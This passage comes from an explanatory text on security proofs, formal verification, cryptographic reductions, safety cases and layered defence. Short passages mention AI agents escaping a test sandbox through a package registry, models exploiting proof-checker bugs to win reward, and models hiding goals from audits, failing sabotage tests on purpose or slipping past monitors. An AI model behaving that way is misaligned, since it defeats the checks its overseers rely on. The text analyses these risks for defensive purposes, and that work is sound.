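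If the programmer had written "at most 100" instead of "below 100", the proof would fail in one case, when n is 100, because an arrival would make the program write to slot 100, just outside the row. The failed proof shows the programmer where the bug is, whereas a test would reveal it only if it filled the row.

A computer can check an invariant quickly, but finding one may take skill. The security rule itself doesn't work as an invariant here. Even if the program has never written outside the row, n could now have any value, so we can't conclude that the next write is safe.

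Good (1986), in *The Foundations of Computer Security*, gives the general form of such a proof. Let R(x, y) be the requirement, which is true when y is an acceptable output for the input x. From the code of a system S, a prover derives a formula F(S, x, y) that describes what S does when it runs. The proof then has to show that

F(S, x, y) → R(x, y) for all x and y

In words, everything the system does is acceptable. Good compares this to testing the system exhaustively against R. Even A1, the Orange Book's top class, required something weaker, because its proofs covered a system's specification and not its running code.

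### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel whose designers left out everything that could run outside it. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

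Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the first proof in 2009, estimated that it took about 20 person-years. Eleven of those were spent on seL4 itself and the rest on tools that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years. Testing had found 16 defects, and work on the proof found another 144. At 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, a program of a million lines would have needed about 2,300 person-years.

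The original proof showed that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires, which also rules out many common programming errors. According to seL4, researchers later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so it no longer depends on the compiler being correct. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues added a proof of confidentiality, the property that one program can't learn another's secrets unless the policy allows it.

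### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

*Pre-QED* (2026) describes how the project turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. Each library had one or more short test programs, called harnesses, that passed it whatever data a fuzzer generated. Software combined a library and a harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor, and then combined that program with a mathematical description of RISC-V and Linux to produce a specification. The specification was roughly that the fuzz test always passes, and nobody had to write any part of it by hand. Claude wrote the proofs, and the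 proof checker Rocq accepted or rejected them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem for one harness is that a single-threaded program, running on the modelled processor and Linux with a fixed amount of memory, exits normally on every input under 64 MB. It never crashes, misuses memory or fails one of its own internal checks. The number of inputs covered has more than 150 million digits. The whole project included 239 harnesses and took a few weeks.

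If the harness for an image library only opens a picture, decodes it and closes it, the proof covers every picture below the size limit, but not an app that resizes the picture or decodes two at once. *Pre-QED* shows that a library can still have bugs when a proof of this kind holds. For 29 of the libraries, it provides replacement harnesses that model every permitted use. Proofs for these harnesses are harder to find, and the paper invites others to look for them.

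A program can also be insecure without crashing. The profile program at the start of this reference opens the password file, sends it to a stranger and exits normally, so a theorem stating that it never crashes could be true.

Google DeepMind has proved stronger properties of libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the unmodified code. A program called Lean checks the proof, so people don't have to read it. But they still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the processor's behaviour, three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

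### Four places where risk remains

A system can be insecure even if its security proof is correct. Kang and Kim identify four things the proof depends on but can't verify: the checker, the mathematical theory behind it, the definitions, and the match between the mathematical model and the real system.

The checker is a program and can have bugs. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and then three more that OpenAI found by having AI attack the checker. An OpenAI agent turned one of these into two ways of proving a false statement. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same bug could have been used to "prove" any program secure. This matters more when AI writes the proofs, because training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for finding a bug in the checker. One remedy is to check each proof with several independently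 written checkers. According to Lean (2026), disagreements between them expose bugs that no single checker would catch.

The theory is the set of axioms and rules that the checker applies. For a claim that a program has no exploit, Kang and Kim show that the theory only has to be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. If the theory proved a program secure and an exploit existed, it could also prove that the exploit works, because running the exploit is a finite calculation. The theory would then contradict itself. No one can completely rule out an inconsistency, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, an ancestor of the one in Lean, turned out to be inconsistent in the early 1970s. But mathematicians rely on the same few theories for nearly everything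 they prove, so inconsistency is probably the smallest of the four risks.

Definitions have failed more often. The Orange Book relied on a definition by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, under which a system is secure if it starts in a secure state and moves only to other secure states. Roughly, a state is secure if nobody has access to a file above their clearance. In the 1980s John McLean described System Z, which satisfies this definition but protects nothing. Whenever someone makes a request, System Z lowers every file to the lowest classification and grants access. A stranger can then read a top-secret file without breaking any rule, because the file is no longer classified as secret. The proof that System Z is secure is valid, because every state it reaches meets the definition.

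Some specialists dismissed the example as stupid and bizarre, since nobody would build such a system. Good replied that the definition was at fault because it accepted an obviously insecure system. Restricting when a file's classification can change would exclude System Z, but it would not show that the new definition was complete. The possible incompleteness worried Good most, because the government was already certifying products on this foundation.

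A less extreme example comes from zlib, a widely used compression library. A theorem about a version written in Lean shows that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The theorem is useful, but it doesn't cover files that the compressor never produced, and an attacker would send the decompressor one of those. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty is shifting to choosing the right specification and model.

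The last risk is that the real system can do something the model can't. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack on the way processors save time by guessing. When a program checks whether a request is allowed, the processor may start on the request before the check finishes. If it guessed wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in a small, fast memory called the cache. Suppose the discarded work read a secret number, 83, and fetched entry 83 of a table. An attacker who times the loading of each entry will find that entry 83 loads fastest, and so learn the secret.

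Böhme uses Spectre to show that seL4's proof of confidentiality did not guarantee confidentiality on real processors. He thinks nobody knew to require the missing property until someone exploited its absence. This is only partly fair to Murray and colleagues, who had excluded timing from their theorem, though few people had foreseen how much a processor could leak through timing. It is also difficult to restate the property. A rule against guessing on the basis of secret data would address Spectre, and a rule about the cache would address the related Meltdown attack, but processors have many other shortcuts and manufacturers keep adding more.

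The mismatch can also lie in software that the proof leaves out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. Kang and Kim apply the same point to the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. Its testers had treated the package registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other machines. A valid proof about the testers' model would not have prevented the escape.

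Böhme proposes treating each successful attack as a counterexample to the proof method as well as to the system. Engineers would repair both and then look for the next attack. Repeating this process brings the model closer to the real system but doesn't guarantee that they match. The other three risks shrink as more people use the same checker, theory and definitions, so a proof still leaves an engineer with much less to worry about than a list of passed tests does.

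### Security as a game

Cryptographers have to make claims about attackers who may use methods nobody has thought of yet, so they define security as a game. In one standard version, the attacker receives the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and picks two messages of equal length. A referee tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it, and gives the attacker the result. The attacker then guesses which message it was. Random guessing wins half the time, and the encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better.

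The game defines a threat model mathematically by specifying what the attacker knows, what they can ask for and how much computation they can use. If it leaves out something that attackers can do, the proof doesn't protect against it. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt a recorded web session by sending the server about a million altered messages and noting which ones it rejected as badly formed. Cryptographers now usually use a stricter game, in which the attacker can also have other messages decrypted.

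Nobody can yet prove outright that a public-key system is secure in such a game, because a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, an open question in computer science. Cryptographers instead prove that breaking the system would require solving a particular mathematical problem, which they assume is hard.

One such problem, learning with errors, starts from a secret list of numbers. Anyone can see a large set of equations about the list, but each answer is slightly wrong. If the answers were exact, a school method for solving simultaneous equations would reveal the list. The errors are supposed to make the answers look random to anyone who doesn't know the list. An encryption system can use these answers to hide a message.

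Suppose an attacker wins the game against this system 60 per cent of the time. A cryptographer can then use the attacker to solve the underlying problem. She takes a set of numbers that may be real answers or may be random, uses them to encrypt a message, and lets the attacker guess. The attacker wins 60 per cent of the time if the numbers are real, but only half the time if they are random, because random numbers hide the message completely. A few hundred rounds are enough to tell which they are. So if nobody can solve the problem, no such attacker exists.

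This replaces separate claims about each encryption system with one claim about a problem that many people can study. But the claim that no efficient method solves the problem is also universal, and the main evidence for it is that experts have tried to find such a method and failed.

### When the hard problem is not hard

In July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) selected SIKE, an encryption system meant to withstand quantum computers, for further study as a possible standard. SIKE's security depended on how hard it was to find a hidden route between two mathematical curves. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the secret key of its smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

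SIKE's security proof was correct, but it showed only that breaking SIKE was as hard as solving a certain mathematical problem, which turned out to be easy. The system required users to publish extra information about their secret keys, and Castryck and Decru broke it by combining this information with a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. Cryptographers had studied the underlying design since 2011. Microsoft had also offered a $50,000 prize for breaking a deliberately small version, and nobody claimed the prize for about a year. Earlier failed attempts to break SIKE were weak evidence that it was secure, because none of them had used the right mathematics.

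The lattice results of November 2026 were much less damaging. An internal Claude model found a new quantum attack on some structured lattice problems, including versions of learning with errors whose equations follow a regular pattern. Two of NIST's current standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use this pattern to keep keys short. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation against these standards than previously known attacks, which were already impractical.

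The attack matters because Anthropic's method runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. When n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, for example, n^(log₂ n) steps increase from 2^100 to 2^121, while 2^n steps increase from 2^1024 to 2^2048. These figures show why longer keys would add much less protection against the new method than cryptographers had expected, though they aren't the actual step counts for attacking ML-KEM.

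CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, and doesn't know whether they will threaten the standards. It advises users to continue moving to the new systems, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the old ones. It also recommends combining systems based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to speed up the move, and called for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI is producing more capable analysis tools.

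Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the regular pattern, and it proved results that strengthen their theoretical basis. CIRG counts both as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. A failed search is some evidence when the model had just found a new attack on a related problem, though one new idea can quickly overturn it, as happened with SIKE.

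A proof about code would show none of this. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs that the company's software implements ML-KEM correctly. If someone broke ML-KEM, those proofs would still be valid, but the software would be correctly implementing a broken standard.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers should prove AI systems safe in much the same way. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

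For an AI that runs a city's water pumps, the world model could be a set of equations for flow and pressure, and the specification could be that no pipe exceeds its pressure limit. This has the same form as Good's formula, where the world model helps supply F and the safety specification is R.

Finding the proofs seemed a serious obstacle at the time. A late 2025 issue of the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* discussed a test of 113 tasks in which models had to translate Python programs into Lean and prove them correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early that year, produced code that compiled on only 12.5 per cent of them. By November 2026, AI agents had written the 6.5 million lines about Signal.

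However, the proofs since 2024 have mostly been about ordinary software, not the behaviour of AI models. Even Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is working to verify Signal's protocols. Such work is valuable for AI safety if it leads to sandboxes and servers that models can't break into, but its aim is narrower than proving a model safe.

### Whether anyone can specify "harmless"

The most common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can write the specification, R, which has to give a definite answer for every possible reply. An explanation of which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed will protect one reader and help another hurt someone. Whether it does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, neither of which is in the text.

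A developer could replace "harmful" with something a computer can calculate, such as a score above 0.5 from a program that classifies replies. A filter that blocks every reply scoring above 0.5 would then be enough to make the theorem true. But the model could still write harmful text that the classifier scores at 0.4, and attackers would look for such text. Like System Z, the filtered model would satisfy the definition without being secure.

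Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises the further difficulty that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear are physical. A proof that an AI will never help to cause an epidemic would need a far better model of human biology and behaviour than any that exists. An inaccurate world model can also make a proof's stated probability meaningless. If a proof puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model leaves out something important, the proof can't justify a bound much better than 1 per cent.

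Supporters can reply that developers can benefit from proofs without defining harmlessness. Developers can prove narrower properties that rule out particular ways of causing harm, for instance that a program running on one customer's data can't read another's. They can also require a proof with any software a model writes. If the proof passes a proof checker, the user doesn't have to trust the model, so this is one of the few safeguards that could work even if the model is the attacker.

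This is a good answer for software with a clear specification, as long as the model can't exploit the checker. It doesn't extend to advice, persuasion or research, where the output has no specification to meet. Cryptography's approach doesn't cover these cases either, because nobody knows how to show that getting round a model's refusals would require solving a hard mathematical problem.

### Safety cases

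Engineers who can't prove a system safe often write a safety case instead. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require one for every offshore installation. A safety case starts with a claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use, and divides it into smaller claims until each has evidence to support it. It also lists its assumptions and its "defeaters", which are objections that would defeat the argument if true.

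In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments available to AI developers by their main claim. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would not try even if it could. For much more capable systems, the developer might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

Unlike a proof, a safety case has no checker that rejects a bad step. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had treated it as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had been flying for 30 years. They took a long period without this kind of accident as proof that it couldn't happen.

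### Failed searches in an AI risk report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. The report focused on Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed it and agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with every argument for it.

The report's main general claims were that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it wasn't capable enough to carry out complicated sabotage without being caught. Because neither claim was certain, the report also described specific ways sabotage might happen and the safeguards against each. The table shows how much each part of the argument depends on someone having looked for a problem and found none.

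| Step | Main evidence | Dependence on a failed search | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent dangerous goals | Audits and behavioural tests found none | Almost complete | The model recognises audits, or shows the goal only in situations nobody tested |
| It can't carry out complex sabotage unnoticed | It did badly at tests of hidden sabotage | Partial: testers saw it fail, but they infer that it couldn't have succeeded | It failed on purpose, or would do better with other tools |
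| Safeguards would catch what it did try | Monitoring, review and access controls | Partial: the controls exist, but their success rate has to come from tests | The model finds a method that the monitoring misses |

A search that finds nothing can be useful evidence if we know how likely it was to find a real problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and an audit would detect such a goal three times out of four. A clean audit then reduces that chance to about 1 per cent. Developers can estimate the detection rate by planting goals in models and checking whether audits find them, as Marks and colleagues did. But if the model recognises the audit, the detection rate may be close to zero, and a clean result would leave the chance of a dangerous goal near 4 per cent.

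The same objection could invalidate several steps at once. A model that recognises tests could hide its goals in an audit and its abilities in a sabotage test, so the two results together are less reassuring than independent results would be.

Other steps can rest on how the system is built. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold its models' weights. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them out takes more than 11 days, however capable the model is. Engineers can examine the limit and might be able to prove that the software enforces it. But the limit protects the weights only if somebody notices the transfer and stops it before it finishes.

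## Layered defence, detection and recovery

The speed limit on Anthropic's servers gives staff time to notice a thief, though it doesn't stop one. Most security teams work on the same principle. They assume that some flaws will remain, limit what an attacker can gain from any one of them, and prepare to catch intruders and repair the damage.

### Limiting what one flaw is worth

In 1975 nobody had a complete method for building large systems without security flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* offered eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, is to give every user and program only the access it needs for its job.

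Least privilege would have made the flaw in the profile program nearly useless to an attacker. If the operating system let that program open only files in the profiles directory, a visitor who entered `../../../etc/passwd` would get an error. The program would still lack its check, but the flaw would expose only profiles that the site already shows.

Access can also be temporary. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* cites sudo on Unix and User Account Control on Windows, which give a user an administrator's powers for one task. An AI agent that is fixing a web page doesn't need the password to the customer database. Without it, an agent that misbehaves or is tricked can't reach the database unless it finds a second flaw.

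### The arithmetic of layers

Defence in depth means arranging safeguards so that an attack has to get past several of them. Suppose there are three, and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1 per cent of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 2 per cent of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share, such as a file format that none of them can read. Those attacks always get through, and so do 0.1 per cent of the rest:

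0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098

That is about 2.1 per cent, or 21 times the earlier figure. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only lower it to 2.01 per cent, while removing the weakness would bring it back to 0.1 per cent.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example with ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time, the same as a single safeguard, if they always fail together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers for generative AI but "nobody says what a layer is worth". Working that out requires measuring how often real layers miss the same attacks.

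### How often real layers fail together

Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, compared 606 pairs of security products that the testing company NSS Labs had attacked with known exploits. For 91 per cent of the pairs, multiplying the two products' miss rates underestimated the share of exploits that got past both, by a factor of 6.1 on average. In one test of nine firewalls, this method predicted that no exploit would get past more than three of them, but eight exploits got past all nine. Frei attributed this to most vendors using the same sources of threat information and so having the same gaps.

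A second product still helped, as single network devices missed 5.8 per cent of exploits on average and pairs missed 0.8 per cent. The choice of pair mattered a great deal. NSS Labs reported that the best pair of intrusion-prevention devices missed two exploits and the worst missed 61. *ALDR* (2011) points out that a product that does well alone can add nothing to those a company already has.

Boggs, Du and Stolfo, in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, found less overlap. They collected spam e-mails with links that infected visitors' computers, sorted the attacks into 36 groups, and tested more than 40 products on them. On average, two products overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. The best antivirus program missed seven groups, and the best system for flagging dangerous websites missed 14. They both missed three groups, close to the 2.7 or so expected by chance,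 and a spam filter caught all three.

Arithmetic explains part of the difference between the two studies. The average product in the second study initially missed 69 per cent of the groups. Two such products would both miss 47 per cent if their failures were independent, and could never both miss more than 69 per cent, so their joint miss rate could not be many times the rate expected by chance.

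Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different safeguards for AI agents missed the same cases. Each safeguard read an agent's proposed action, such as a command to delete files, and decided whether to allow it. One safeguard used 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two judges missed the same cases far more often than chance would predict, and using judges from different companies helped little. The fixed patterns and a judge missed the same cases about as often as independent safeguards would, although the data were too limited to prove independence.

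| Pair of layers | Missed by each | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firewalls, 2013 average (Frei) | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% |
| Two antivirus products, average (Frei) | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% |
| Best antivirus and best website checker (Boggs and colleagues) | 19% and 39% | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| Two AI judges (Yang) | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge (Yang) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

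The pairs of layers closest to independence work in different ways or examine different data. But using a different method is not enough if the layer performs poorly. The rules missed 53 per cent of a set of cloud computing cases, which they were not written for. Adding a set of cloud rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

These figures are averages over attacks that nobody designed to beat the combination. An attacker with one of the eight exploits that passed all nine firewalls gets through every time. Yang likewise warns that an attacker who has studied the fixed rules can word a harmful action to avoid all of them.

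### The intruder's dilemma

Getting in is usually only the start of an attack. The intruder may still have to find passwords, move to other machines and copy data out. Richard Bejtlich's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) argues that this reverses the usual asymmetry. An intruder needs only one way in, but after that the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder to start responding. The intruder is then relying on a universal claim, that none of their actions will be noticed, which a single alert refutes.

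If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 20 per cent chance of being noticed, the intruder stays unnoticed with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. With 20 steps, the probability is about 1 per cent. Bejtlich noted that a bigger break-in is therefore more likely to be detected. Least privilege and layered defences also aid detection because they force the intruder to take more steps.

Bejtlich cautioned that the security team must be able to see the signs, and other people often control the computers. If each step has only a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, the intruder stays unseen through all ten steps 60 per cent of the time. The steps, like layers, can also share a weakness. If each step normally has a 20 per cent chance of being noticed, but 30 per cent of intruders have a stolen administrator's password that makes everything they do look normal, about 38 per cent of all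 intruders stay unseen.

### False alarms, slow responses and single steps

To notice an intruder, defenders also have to tell real alerts from false ones. Suppose a company's computers record a million harmless events a day, and its detector wrongly flags one in 1,000. The intruder's ten steps produce two real alerts on average, among 1,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 167 hours of work a day. Adding layers makes this worse, because their false alarms need checking too.

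Detection can also come too late. When Boggs and colleagues retested their products over several weeks, the average product recognised 11 of the 36 groups of attacks at first and 27 eventually, but the late detections came an average of 5.7 days after the attack. An intruder who needs only a few hours would have finished by then. Securosis' *Making Bets* quotes the question Bejtlich uses to test a security team: "How fast can you detect and correct failures?"

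The intruder's dilemma is least useful against harm that takes one step. Yang's examples are an AI agent deleting a company's working database or publishing a password. If defenders have a 20 per cent chance of noticing that step, they miss it 80 per cent of the time. Even when they notice it, the alert may come too late to prevent the loss, so a safeguard has to block the action beforehand.

### Recovery and lasting repairs

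NIST divides cybersecurity risk management into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The last three matter most once protection has failed. A company can then disconnect the affected machines, change stolen passwords and restore lost data from backups.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study how much a defender should spend on finding flaws and how much on repairing them after a break-in. In their model, the defender commits to a plan, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for flaws. In one example, two plans both leave a 58 per cent chance of a break-in, but the one with faster repair cuts the average time under the attacker's control from 0.58 units to 0.25. If the defender is fast enough at both finding and repairing flaws, searching is no longer worthwhile and the attacker gives up.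 The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes an attacker who weighs costs against benefits.

Before setting up the game, Majumdar and Chavan prove a theorem about when repeated testing and repair will close every hole. It applies to a fixed, finite list of N possible attacks and has three conditions:

- In every round of testing, each open attack has at least a probability ε of being found.
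- Developers successfully fix every attack they find.
- No later change undoes an earlier fix.

The probability that any attack is still open after t rounds is then at most

N · (1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 attacks and a 1 per cent chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds are enough to close them all with 95 per cent confidence.

The guarantee fails if fixes don't last. Suppose each new fix has a 1 per cent chance of undoing any given earlier one. Once 100 fixes are in place, each new fix undoes one old fix on average, so progress stalls with 900 attacks still open. This is a concern for language models, because further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

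It is also hard to tell whether a fix worked. If an attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the fix does nothing, a single retest will still fail to reproduce the attack 80 per cent of the time. Majumdar and Chavan therefore say that a developer must state an acceptable failure rate and show evidence for it. Showing that an attack now works less than 1 per cent of the time takes about 300 retests without a successful attack, by the 3/n rule.

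One practical suggestion is for developers to keep a growing collection of past attacks and harmless requests, and to test every update on both. An update that blocks everything would fail on the harmless requests. But an update that passes may still fail on variations of the cases in the collection.

The theorem also changes if the list of attacks keeps growing, for example because a model can read longer and longer documents. Suppose the list is endless and developers fix the first attack in round one, the second in round two, and so on. They will eventually fix any given attack, but they will never have fixed them all.

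### Layered safeguards around an AI model

An AI company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, check requests and replies with separate filters, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns of use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that several independent, overlapping layers may be advisable. It counts controls outside the model, such as those on equipment and reagents, among these layers, but warns that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own.

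Nuclear engineers have used layered defence most systematically, but some of their methods don't transfer to AI. A second pump protects a reactor if the first wears out, but a second copy of a language model will probably misread any request that the first misreads. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes redundant hardware as less applicable to AI and notes that the failure rates of AI safeguards are harder to assess.

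Yang's results suggest that a company should combine safeguards that work in different ways, instead of adding more language models. Controls on reagents are promising because they don't depend on how anyone words a request to a model.

Safeguards can share weaknesses unrelated to how they work. Dung and Mai examined seven AI alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques would fail under the same conditions. One such condition is that safety is too expensive or reduces performance too much. A company under commercial pressure might then weaken several safeguards at once. Their analysis is theoretical and covers alignment techniques, not filters against misuse, but commercial pressure could affect filters too.

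The intruder's dilemma applies when someone misusing a model needs its help throughout a long project, because each of their many requests gives the developer a chance to notice and close the account. It also applies to a misbehaving model, provided the model can't interfere with the monitoring. The dilemma offers little protection when one answer is enough to do the harm, and none when people run a downloaded model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask.

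### Harm that nobody can undo

Recovery works when the defender can restore what was lost. A company can rebuild a deleted database from a backup, replace a stolen password, or withdraw a faulty model from its own servers. The incident still does damage, such as lost work or a day without service, but the damage is limited, and the company can learn from what happened.

Other harms have no such remedy. A hospital can't make stolen medical records secret again, and an AI company can't recall copies of a model's weights. If a model helps someone make a weapon that kills people, closing the account and retraining the model may prevent a second attack but won't bring back the victims. Majumdar and Chavan's theorem doesn't cover the harm from the first attack, because it guarantees only that each hole is eventually closed, and the damage has already happened when an incident reveals the hole.

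When harm is irreversible, the defender has to stop the attack before the harm occurs. Detection can still help if the harm comes at the end of a long process. In the ten-step attack, if only the last step is irreversible, the defender has an 87 per cent chance of noticing at least one of the first nine. The other 13 per cent of attacks reach the last step unnoticed, and noticing the rest helps only if the defender responds quickly enough to stop them before that step.

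The chance that at least one attack gets through every layer also grows with the number of attempts. If three independent layers together let through 0.1 per cent of attacks, 100 independent attempts have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success. With the shared weakness, the chance is 88 per cent. A company can accept such odds for a database that it can restore by the next morning, but they can't support a claim that an irreversible harm will never happen, because a single successful attack would make that claim false.

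## When claims of insecurity cannot be refuted

Every layer of defence takes resources to run, and after a few years without an incident somebody will suggest removing one. If the security team replies that the company would be insecure without it, no observation can prove the team wrong. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, built a general argument about security advice on this difficulty, and the argument also applies to warnings about AI.

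### Why nothing refutes "you need this"

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that if "secure" means that nobody will ever guess a password, a correct guess proves the password insecure, but no amount of trouble-free use proves it secure. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. Anyone who calls that password insecure can reply that he has been lucky so far.

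A single correct guess would refute the claim that a random password of more than 40 characters is sufficient for security. A different claim is that such a password is necessary, so anyone with a shorter one is insecure. To refute that, a critic would have to produce a shorter password that is secure, and nobody can observe that a password is secure.

| Claim | What would refute it | Can anyone observe that? |
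|---|---|---|
| "X is sufficient for security" | A system with X that someone breaks into | Yes |
| "X is necessary for security" | A system without X that nobody will ever break into | No |
| "Without X you are insecure" | The same | No |

The same evidence can seem to support both kinds of claim. If investigators examine 1,000 guessed passwords and find that all were short, the result is consistent with "long passwords are enough" and also with "only long passwords are enough". An adviser who mistakenly infers the second claim from the first will never find a case that disproves it.

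Mathematical proof partly solves this problem, because it can refute some claims about what security requires. For example, the profile program that exposed the password file doesn't have to strip dots from user names to be secure. The version that looks names up in a fixed table strips nothing and provably never opens a forbidden file. But "secure" here means only that the program obeys one written rule, and harm in the real world also depends on what attackers can do.

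Herley finds the same asymmetry in the assumptions about attackers used in proofs. One successful attack refutes the assumption that attackers can't do something, but years without a theft don't refute the assumption that they can steal a file of hashed passwords. Every proof that a security measure is necessary relies on an assumption that attackers can do something.

### Rules that add up to the impossible

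A new attack is a reason to add a security measure, but no observation shows that an old one is unnecessary. Herley concludes that lists of measures tend to grow and that any mistakes in them remain.

Passwords are his main example. Advisers tell people to make every password random, use a different one for each account and never write any down. Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User* that such rules become impossible to follow as the number of accounts grows. Suppose a user has 100 accounts and each password contains 40 random bits, as much randomness as 40 coin tosses. The passwords alone come to 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits. The user also has to remember which password belongs to which account. There are 100! ways to match them (100 × 99 × 98 × ... × 1), which adds log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. Memorising the total of 4,525 bits is equivalent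 to memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

Each rule protects against some attack, but problems arise when advisers treat all the rules as necessary at once. People could easily use 100 different passwords if they were allowed to write them down.

Herley found no organisation that supported the usual password rules with testable claims or evidence of better outcomes. The rules may still be useful, but nobody learns whether they are. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and van Oorschot describe an assumption that went untested for about three decades. In the late 1970s, Morris and Thompson recommended requiring digits and special characters because they assumed users would then choose random-looking strings. They also recommended storing only hashes of passwords, which made it hard to check what users chose. When researchers eventually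 measured the effect, they found that the assumption was false.

Some security rules that look hard to test can be tested by checking whether they have their intended effect. The rule that people must change their passwords regularly assumes that an old password won't help an attacker guess the new one. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption and found that many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. They didn't need to find a secure password to do this.

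### Why "it improves security" has the same problem

Few engineers think a system is either perfectly secure or worthless, so they usually claim that a measure improves security. Better outcomes among people who use the measure would confirm that claim. But Herley notes that if users and non-users fare equally well, a supporter can still explain the result in several ways.

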